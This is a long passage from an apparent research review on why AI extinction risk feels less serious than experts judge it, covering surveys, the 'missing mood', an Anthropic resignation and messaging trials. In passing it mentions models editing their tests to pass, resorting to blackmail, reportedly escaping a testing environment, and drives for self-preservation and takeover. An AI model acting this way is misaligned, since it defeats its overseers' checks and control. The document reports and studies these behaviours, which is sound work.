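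The machine video made people feel more positive about language models. Viewers rated their overall feelings at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 among people who watched no video. This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that seeing AI as a machine is soothing. If people judge risk partly by how much they like something, as the affect heuristic implies, these viewers should also have felt less danger, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask about danger. The viewers also felt more confident about getting language models to do what they wanted, so the video may have pleased them by making the technology seem manageable.

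A mechanical explanation may make people like an AI system more while also helping them notice its mistakes. In the follow-up, participants answered factual questions with help from an imaginary language model, some of whose answers contradicted themselves. People who had watched the machine video accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62% across all the groups. Their acceptance of consistent answers did not fall in the same way.

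### A friendly face and an informed user

An agent-like appearance can also be reassuring. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. Some used a chatbot called "David", which had a photograph of a man and a friendly manner. Others used one with a code for a name, a picture of a computer and a stiff, procedural style. Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

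The design of the chatbot had no direct effect on trust. But people who found it more human-like tended to think it more competent, and those who thought it more competent saw less risk in its advice. These are correlations, and something else, such as a generally trusting character, could explain them. Overall, though, people who found the chatbot more human-like rated the risk slightly higher (a correlation of 0.10). "Human-like" evidently covers both a pleasant adviser and a machine with plans of its own, and there is no reason to expect people to react to both in the same way.

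Reani and colleagues also asked people how much they knew about finance. Those who claimed more knowledge saw more risk, with a correlation of 0.17. After controlling for age, education, trust and other differences, each extra point of claimed knowledge on the seven-point scale was associated with about 0.11 points more perceived risk. The link between how human the AI seemed and how competent it seemed was also weaker among people who claimed more knowledge.

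This result is evidence against any general rule that familiarity with a subject makes its risks seem smaller, but we can't infer from it how an AI engineer feels about catastrophe. The participants rated their own knowledge of investments, the thing that could lose them money. An engineer knows how a model computes its output, which is closer to knowing how the chatbot works than to knowing how markets crash.

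### An experiment on looking at the numbers

None of these four studies had people inspect code or weights and then rate how dangerous the system felt. Rush's remark suggests that inspecting them would calm people, but people who are already calm may be more likely to choose work with weights.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Engineers and members of the public would read the same page about a model that had edited its tests to make them easier. Each person would then spend ten minutes on one of four randomly assigned tasks: scrolling through the model's weights and the code that runs it, reading a log of the same incident, reading an explanation that the model is only arithmetic, or checking an unrelated spreadsheet. The third group is needed because the idea that AI is mathematics might calm people who have never seen the weights, and the fourth because any dull task might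 calm people.

Participants would then rate how dangerous the model felt and estimate the probability that it would do serious damage if it controlled a company's server. Half would estimate the probability first, in case estimating it changes how dangerous the model feels. All participants would also decide whether to let the model run on a computer holding their own files, since their ratings may not match the risks they are willing to take.

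If scrolling through the weights lowered the rating but not the probability, the experiment would have produced the gap between feeling and judgment in a laboratory. If it lowered both, participants would be mistaking the harmless look of the numbers for evidence of safety. If the people who saw the weights answered like those who saw the spreadsheet, looking at a model's internals would not explain why anyone is calm about AI, at least over ten minutes.

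The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Asking everyone the same questions before and after would cut this to about 160 if the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.8. Finding that many engineers would be hard, and those who have looked at weights for years may already be as calm as they will get. Researchers could also follow newly hired engineers through their first year and ask them every month how dangerous the models feel and how dangerous they judge them to be. Some of the new engineers would work on weights and others on documentation or sales tools. If a manager assigned these jobs at random, temperament would be unlikely to explain any difference that developed between the two groups.

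## What informed people estimate and what they do

In several surveys, AI experts have said how dangerous they think the technology is. The questions were about opinions and probabilities, not feelings, so the answers show considered judgements at best. What people do about the danger is separate evidence and is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Concern and unfamiliarity among AI experts

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth worked on AI safety. Overall, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the paper's detailed results).

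Although 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered every question, at least 20% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated (77 + 43 − 100). An exaggerated risk can still deserve some attention, so a person can agree that researchers should be concerned without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

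Many of these experts knew how AI systems work but not the arguments about where AI might lead. One basic idea in AI safety is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the experts knew at least a fair amount about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Similarly, 58% had never heard of scalable oversight or knew only the name. It means keeping control of systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them.

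The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Experts who were more familiar with the safety literature were more likely to hold the second view. Among experts who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

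Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Still, the result matters for explaining why people feel calm, because an engineer who thinks of AI as a tool and feels no alarm has no gap between feeling and judgement. The gap is more likely among people in the other cluster, but the survey did not measure how they felt.

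### What researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts runs the largest survey of AI researchers. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. The median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some researchers gave very high figures. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

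Only about one in ten of the invited researchers took part, and some of the others chose not to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the previous round after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. If sceptics often react like Dietterich, the median is too high. In the extreme case where everyone who didn't answer would have given less than 10%, only about 4% of the 19,874 people invited would have given 10% or more (0.51 × 1,489 ÷ 19,874).

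The sample may also miss worried people. AI Impacts thinks the sample under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it recruited from. Surveys of self-selected groups give even higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They know the arguments well, but many chose their careers because they found those arguments convincing.

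Researchers' opinions on policy roughly match their estimates. In Field's survey, 49% wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" or never. In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

### Experts and the public

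*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 possible developments, drawn at random from a list of 71 that ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts rated the risk to themselves at 19 on average, and the public rated it at 35. The experts rated the benefit at 15 on average, and the public rated it at −5.

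The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. The equations that best predicted a person's overall verdict on AI from their ratings of risk and benefit were

experts: verdict = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: verdict = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit,

with each rating divided by 100. Benefit therefore counted about three times as much as risk for the experts and twice as much for the public. If the experts had seen as much risk as the public did, their average verdict would have fallen by only about 3 points on the 200-point scale. The same change in perceived risk would have moved the public's verdict by nearly 6.

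People who saw more benefit in AI generally saw less risk, as the affect heuristic predicts, but the correlation was weaker among the experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Perhaps experts rely less on how much they like the technology overall. But the ratings cover AI's everyday uses as well as its worst ones, so an expert could see little personal risk in most of the 71 developments and still fear one of them. However, the public thought the statement "AI will destroy humanity" more likely to come true than the experts did.

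*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the German public, found that perceived risk and benefit explained 96% of the variation in how good or bad people considered the 71 developments. Their verdict on a development was not significantly related to how likely they thought it was. Asking people only how bad an AI future would be will therefore reveal little about whether they expect it.

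SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it down.

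The 53% is hard to reconcile with the public's answers to a more specific question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports probabilities given in May and June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at predicting events. The public put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 35%. The destruction of humanity would count as such an event, so the public's estimate for it by that date should be no higher. The two polls questioned different people, and some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of a time after 2050, but it seems more likely that many who chose "somewhat likely" were expressing unease than estimating a probability above one half.

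Experts' estimates also vary greatly depending on the event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. Its 272 participants considered 24 kinds of risk.

| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 10% |
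| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same catastrophe, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
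| Delphi participants | Harm such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years, if AI development continues as usual | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |

A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may not have anything like extinction in mind. If "catastrophe" includes any event that causes $100 billion in damage, it covers harm that a single hurricane can do. We can't judge whether an expert is too calm for her stated probability without knowing which outcome she is estimating.

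### Whether a stated probability is a judgement

People can answer even a precisely worded question with a number they don't really believe. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of various disasters. Their median for extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" instead, after showing them examples such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) and dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). Their median was 1 in 30 million.

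The first answer is 600,000 times the second. With eight billion people alive, 2% corresponds to an average toll of 160 million deaths, and 1 in 30 million to fewer than 300. Someone who believed the lower figure could reasonably worry more about falling off a ladder, but anyone who believed the risk was 2% should want governments to treat AI as an emergency.

One explanation is that people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely picks something near the bottom of that range, such as 2%. When the same person sees odds of 1 in 300,000 for lightning, she looks for a number that seems small by comparison. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. It also doesn't show that the lower figure better reflects what people believe, because the rare examples could have lowered their estimates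 just as the percentages raised them.

The experiment did not include experts or superforecasters. When asked for percentages, experts gave AI extinction a median probability of 3%, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Both groups probably have steadier opinions, the experts because they have already thought about the subject and the superforecasters because they regularly work with probabilities. But even an effect a thousandth as large as the one in the experiment would turn an estimate of 10% into about 1 in 6,000.

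AI researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, they gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio notes that the people who ran the survey don't fully understand the 56-year difference. The researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction could also be sensitive to wording.

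People can also copy estimates from each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction. The paper warns that the models' 10% is not an independent judgement and probably echoes their training data, including published polls of experts. A busy researcher who has read that her colleagues say 10% could likewise repeat that figure. Copying can't explain all the answers, since researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 100%, but it could explain some of the clustering near the median.

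In a 2022 survey, 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took these numbers at face value and was baffled by the field's behaviour. On social media and in mainstream venues, he saw nothing like the seriousness he would expect if half the profession thought that. He suspected that many researchers assume things will go well by default and see no need to change course until they have overwhelming evidence otherwise.

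Bensinger's explanation relies partly on two meanings of "conservative", which Yudkowsky had illustrated with a toll bridge. A planner making a conservative forecast of the bridge's income assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use it. An engineer designing the bridge conservatively assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A researcher who wants to sound sober about AI may make the planner's assumption when the decision requires the engineer's. Bensinger also thought that researchers expect future systems to resemble current ones, wait for others to show alarm first, and think about extinction as detachedly as people think about myths.

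One reader replied that Bensinger had misunderstood what the survey measured. The reader argued that many machine learning researchers have no probability of extinction in mind, because they distrust long theoretical arguments that lack direct evidence and so don't seriously consider extinction as an outcome. In the reader's view, they will give a number if a survey asks for one, but it doesn't express a belief they hold. The reader also pointed out that people who answer surveys about AI risk may be unusually interested in it.

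If the reply is right, many supposed cases of the gap are not real ones, because a researcher who writes 10% and feels nothing may never have concluded that the chance is 10%. But the reply can't be right about everyone. Carlsmith worked through a long argument to reach his 5%, revised the figure when he changed his mind, and went to work on the problem, all while the danger felt unreal. For the average survey respondent, the reply is plausible but untested. A researcher who believed her own estimate would give roughly the same figure in percentages and in odds, and again a month later if nothing relevant had happened. She would also never rate extinction by 2050 as more likely than extinction by 2100. A second questionnaire sent to the same people would be enough to check this.

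Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a different objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims, unlike religious ones, have to be falsifiable. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against a record of past extinctions, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone's 10% estimate is accurate, but not to doubt that they believe it.

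### The missing mood

Luke Muehlhauser and his colleagues at the funder Open Philanthropy had spoken to many machine learning researchers who, sometimes only after discussion and argument, claimed to see a 5%, 15% or even 40% chance that AI would destroy civilization within a few decades. According to *Musk's non-missing mood* (Muehlhauser, 2021), many of them didn't seem upset or worried and weren't doing anything in particular about the risk. Muehlhauser called this a "missing mood", a term he borrowed from the economist Bryan Caplan.

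Muehlhauser contrasted this with Elon Musk's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast. When asked about AI, Musk stared at the table, took a deep breath and said that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow down, but nobody had listened. Muehlhauser thought that Musk felt the danger viscerally. He also believed Musk's claim that he founded Neuralink, which develops implants that connect brains to computers, to avert a catastrophe, though he doubted the plan would work.

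Muehlhauser argues that people who believed this would be upset, and that since these people aren't, they don't quite believe it. The strength of this argument depends on how often sincere believers are visibly upset. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of researchers who really believe in a 15% chance seem calm in conversation, and that 95% of those who only say they believe it seem calm. The likelihood ratio for calm is then 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63. Someone who starts out 80% confident that a researcher is sincere should drop to about 72% after seeing that she is calm. Calm would be strong evidence of insincerity only if nearly all sincere believers looked distressed.

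Believing there is a 10% chance of dying within a decade probably doesn't keep most people visibly shaken. An American man of 65 has well over a 10% chance of dying within ten years, and more or less knows it, but mostly talks about other things. One reader of Muehlhauser made a similar point about cancer. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since a 65-year-old has had a long time to expect his own death and does not expect his grandchildren to die with him.

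People may also get used to the belief. Another reader, Robert, argued that a person's anxiety returns to its usual level within weeks or months of almost any bad news, even a terminal diagnosis. An interviewer who meets a researcher only once could easily miss the early distress. Habituation explains less well the calm of Muehlhauser's researchers who accepted the danger only after an argument with him or his colleagues, because they had hardly had time to get used to it.

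Robert also wrote that he thought it highly probable that AI would kill his young children. He had harangued everyone he knew, but they put up with it and ignored him, and his wife became angry at what she considered a depressing attitude. Seeing nothing he could do, he stopped talking about it and settled into what he called "hedonistic fatalism". At a party he would have seemed unworried, even though his estimate of the risk was much higher than most.

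Powerlessness seems to have mattered in his case as much as habituation. It is a less convincing excuse for AI researchers, who could at least leave the field, move to safety research or speak up. But what a person does should depend on how much difference she can make as well as on how great the danger is. If an engineer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether she stays or resigns, she would expect resigning to save nobody, and she might keep working and put the subject out of her mind.

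Other people choose to stay composed. A researcher can decide that letting her mood follow the state of the world would only exhaust her, and that she needs to think clearly to work on the problem. If this explanation is right, people will be more frightened in private than in public. Comparing public statements with confidential interviews could test this.

The remaining explanation is that the person is insincere or, more mildly, that she gave a number to be agreeable at the end of a long argument. If so, we would expect her estimate to show the instability that the 1-in-X question revealed, and we would expect her not to give anything up for her belief. Her calm in conversation doesn't favor this explanation over the others, because all of them predict it.

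Musk's later career suggests that mood is an unreliable guide to conduct. His mood matched the danger when he spoke to Rogan, but he then founded xAI, which builds the kind of system he had warned about. He may have judged that someone would build it anyway and that he should be among them.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after working at OpenAI, and explained why on X. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

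Two colleagues who stayed at the company backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who had led the blind audit of the model with a hidden preference for chocolate, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

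If Coxon's account is accurate, AI danger feels less serious than informed people judge it to be partly because those who sound measured in interviews are hiding their fear. His account is the best available evidence that their calm is deliberate, but it is one man's report of what unnamed colleagues told him. Marks's remark about seniority has several possible explanations. Senior staff see more of the unreleased models, they have more influence and so more reason to dwell on the danger, and people who joined early often did so because they already took the risk seriously.

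Many members of the public didn't believe that AI researchers think this way. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* lists the motives people suggested instead: campaigning for regulation, promoting themselves, or trying to raise the companies' share prices. Others thought the belief had to be fake because anyone who held it would be bombing data centres instead of posting on social media. This is a cruder form of the missing-mood argument, which treats a lack of sadness, rather than a lack of violence, as evidence of insincerity.

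Goedecke replies that people in this circle have been publishing the same fear since the 2000s, when the idea was science fiction and nobody had an AI company to promote. This is strong evidence that the early writers were sincere, but weaker evidence about executives who arrived later and have shares to sell. He also explains why a believer might work in AI. Many researchers think that a superintelligent AI which shares human values could protect humanity, and that the first one built will be able to stop all the others. On those assumptions, a person who fears AI has a reason to build it first, and bombing a few data centres would achieve nothing. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports a plainer explanation from Coxon, who says that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster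 if they stop.

The response to Coxon's post also suggests that public alarm depends little on new information. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference partly to timing, since by September most Americans opposed building data centres near them. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Nobody measured whether people who read the post felt more afraid a month later or raised their estimates of the danger.

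Most of these informed people presumably went on using chatbots, as SmarterArticles observes of the worried majority in the YouGov poll. This is poor evidence that they don't mean what they say, because one person giving up chatbots would not make extinction any less likely.

### Money and signatures

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than words or moods. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told the outlet that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he still has a financial interest in the industry. But someone who only wanted to promote AI companies would have been unlikely to leave at that point. His sacrifice is much better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right about what his former colleagues believe.

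People also tell stories about AI researchers who have stopped paying into their pensions, but these are less informative than they seem. A 10% chance that everyone dies before a researcher retires lowers the expected value of her pension by 10%, which is less than she gains if her employer adds 50 pence to every pound she saves. So she can sincerely believe in the 10% risk and keep saving. If she stops, she probably thinks the risk is much higher, or wants to spend the money anyway and is using the risk to justify it.

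Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for the same kind of evidence in whole economies. Savings are useless to people who are dead, so savers who fear extinction should demand a higher return before they agree to put off spending. Suppose they would accept r₀ a year after inflation in a safe world, and that each year brings a probability m that everybody dies. They will then want a return r such that

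(1 − m) × (1 + r) = 1 + r₀.

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, is about 1.05% a year. If savers in general agreed with Hubinger, interest rates on ten-year loans should be roughly one percentage point higher than they would otherwise be, for example about 2.1% instead of 1%. Savers who expect AI to make everyone rich should also demand higher rates, because people who expect to be wealthy have less reason to save now. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome soon.

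Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later found that long-term American bond yields fell, on average, around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields should rise if people increasingly expect either catastrophe or abundance, but they could fall if the releases made people less certain about their future incomes and so keener to save.

Interest rates respond to government borrowing, central banks and much else, so a one-point effect would be hard to isolate. They are also weak evidence of what informed people think. A few thousand AI researchers don't have enough money to move the market for government bonds, and most investors with that much money have never heard of instrumental convergence. At most, low rates suggest that investors as a group did not think extinction was likely. We can't tell from them whether anyone thought it was likely but did not feel the danger.

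The largest collective action by people inside the industry is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, the letter asked the United States government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment.

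The signatures show that some people who have stayed are also concerned about the speed of development. They also fit Coxon's explanation of why worried researchers keep working, because someone who believes that stopping alone would only help a competitor has good reason to ask a government to slow everyone down at once. But adding a name is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, especially once the founders have added theirs. A signatory might put the chance of extinction at only 1%, or worry mainly about cyberattacks, while a colleague who put it at 30% might have refused to sign because they believed that a slower America would lose the race to a more reckless developer.

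## Trials of ways to make the risk feel real

Researchers worried enough to sign an open letter have little to learn from hearing the arguments again. Campaigners and scientists have tried to make the danger feel real to such researchers or to the public through personal stories, talks, demonstrations, games and news of real accidents. Few of these methods have been tested in controlled trials, and the most careful trials were about medical appointments and satellites.

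### Writing oneself into the event

Ashkinaze and colleagues built the As-If Machine, a web application that helps a person write a story about her own life during an event that has not happened. A published story can only show what the event would do to somebody else. The researchers expected a story set in the writer's own home and job to make the event feel less distant to her.

The writer first fills in a form about her circumstances. One language model uses her answers to write an opening in which the event reaches her, a second predicts how it would affect her, and a third works both into a plot. She reads the opening and continues the story. Whenever she pauses, a fourth model offers a few more words, which she can accept or ignore. People who tried an early version objected when the software described their feelings, so its makers instructed it to describe only events. In the experiments,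 participants wrote about the worry and panic themselves, and the software mostly added settings such as streets and kitchens.

The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes using the machine to write a story in which they needed a medical specialist but had to wait 14 months because the US government had cut grants for training specialists. The second experiment had 894 participants and concerned a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic, and another used the machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about the topic scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations.

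| Compared with | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: attitudes | Satellite security: closeness | Satellite security: attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

"Closeness" covers how clearly people could imagine the event affecting them and how relevant the issue felt to their lives. "Attitudes" covers how much they valued the work and wanted to fund it and, in the second experiment, whether they would vote against politicians who cut it.

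The expert's story about science funding described a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. Its readers imagined something good happening to someone else, while the machine's users imagined something bad happening to themselves, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the personal details.

The machine made both topics feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed opinions about satellites much more than opinions about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the preceding two years. The two experiments also used different questions about attitudes, which may explain part of the difference.

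Neither experiment concerned AI risk, and neither recruited experts. The effects were generally smaller among participants who said they knew the topic. In the first experiment, the machine raised closeness by 0.55 standard deviations more than the expert's story did among people who knew little about science funding, and by 0.16 more among the rest, whose attitudes hardly changed. The second experiment showed the same pattern, but the pattern was statistically clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

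This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the machine on AI researchers, but it isn't conclusive. In both experiments, the machine mainly reduced the number of people who felt that the issue had very little to do with their lives. A calm researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% knows the topic well but may still feel that way, and the results don't show how the machine affects people who are both informed and detached.

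Extinction may also be harder to write about than a long wait for a doctor. In the satellite exercise, 37% of the substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes to satellites changed anyway, so a story can have some effect on people who doubt parts of it. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the writing, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

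### A talk, some readings and five headlines

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's estimates changed. Audience members estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment if companies go ahead largely unimpeded.

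Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised them.

| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
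| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 in favour of a real upward movement. They compared the hypothesis that each change was equally likely to go up or down with the hypothesis that fitted their data best, in which 29 changes out of 35 go up. This overstates the evidence, because they picked the second hypothesis after seeing the answers. Giving equal weight to every possible proportion x of upward changes produces a lower ratio:

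∫₀¹ x²⁹(1 − x)⁶ dx ÷ 0.5³⁵ ≈ 588.

That is still very strong evidence that the audience's answers rose, but not that the arguments caused the increase. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and they acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel pressure to raise their answers, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was also evaluating his own talk. About half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and those who did started with estimates far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023.

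The differences between newcomers and experts are also hard to interpret. Kestin and Soares asked people after the talk how much they had known before it, and those it surprised might have rated their earlier knowledge too low. In any case, an expert who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change her estimate when she hears it again. The talk might still have made her more afraid, but the survey covered probabilities and priorities, not fear.

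To test written arguments on AI experts, Field gave survey participants articles about AI safety and then asked some of the survey questions again. They became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. They generally liked the articles, especially an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, so experts can evidently like such an article without changing their minds much.

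*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest trial of messages about extinction, a set of three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines and passages about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

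The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that rise was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so someone could have given a higher rating because they thought AI was more powerful, without thinking a catastrophe was more likely.

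Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation. In the second experiment, the headlines about existential threats lowered people's ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the ratings rose by 0.11, a difference that could easily be chance. People in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. These results don't support Weber's warning that a new fear can push out an old one, at least when people read five headlines in one sitting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the distraction could still occur elsewhere, such as in what governments choose to fund.

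Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate stories of extinction to their own lives. They recommend emphasising jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and say that a test of messages on 1,063 people supports this advice. Several of them work in advocacy or communications, so they have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people. Their approach may win support for regulation without making extinction feel more real, since it directs attention to other dangers.

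### Demonstrations, scenarios and games

A demonstration lets people see a model misbehave rather than just read that it might. The blackmail report that Hou and colleagues included among their warnings came from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". Anthropic measured how often models from several developers resorted to blackmail, not how readers reacted. Participants who read the report also read two other alarming texts, so the effect of the blackmail report alone is unknown.

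Carlsmith's worry became more vivid through contact with new AI systems, but ordinary contact may not have that effect on most people. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. This did not make them feel more at risk, but it did make them more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policies. The risk in question was to people's livelihoods, not their lives, and a helpful chatbot is a poor demonstration of danger, though it is what most people encounter when they use AI.

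Scenarios are meant to give readers a concrete picture of the danger, which Carlsmith and Harris said they lacked. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the result. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The dates, memos and political manoeuvres make the story much more concrete than an image of whirling knives. There appears to be no controlled trial of whether it changes readers' fears or their estimates of the risk.

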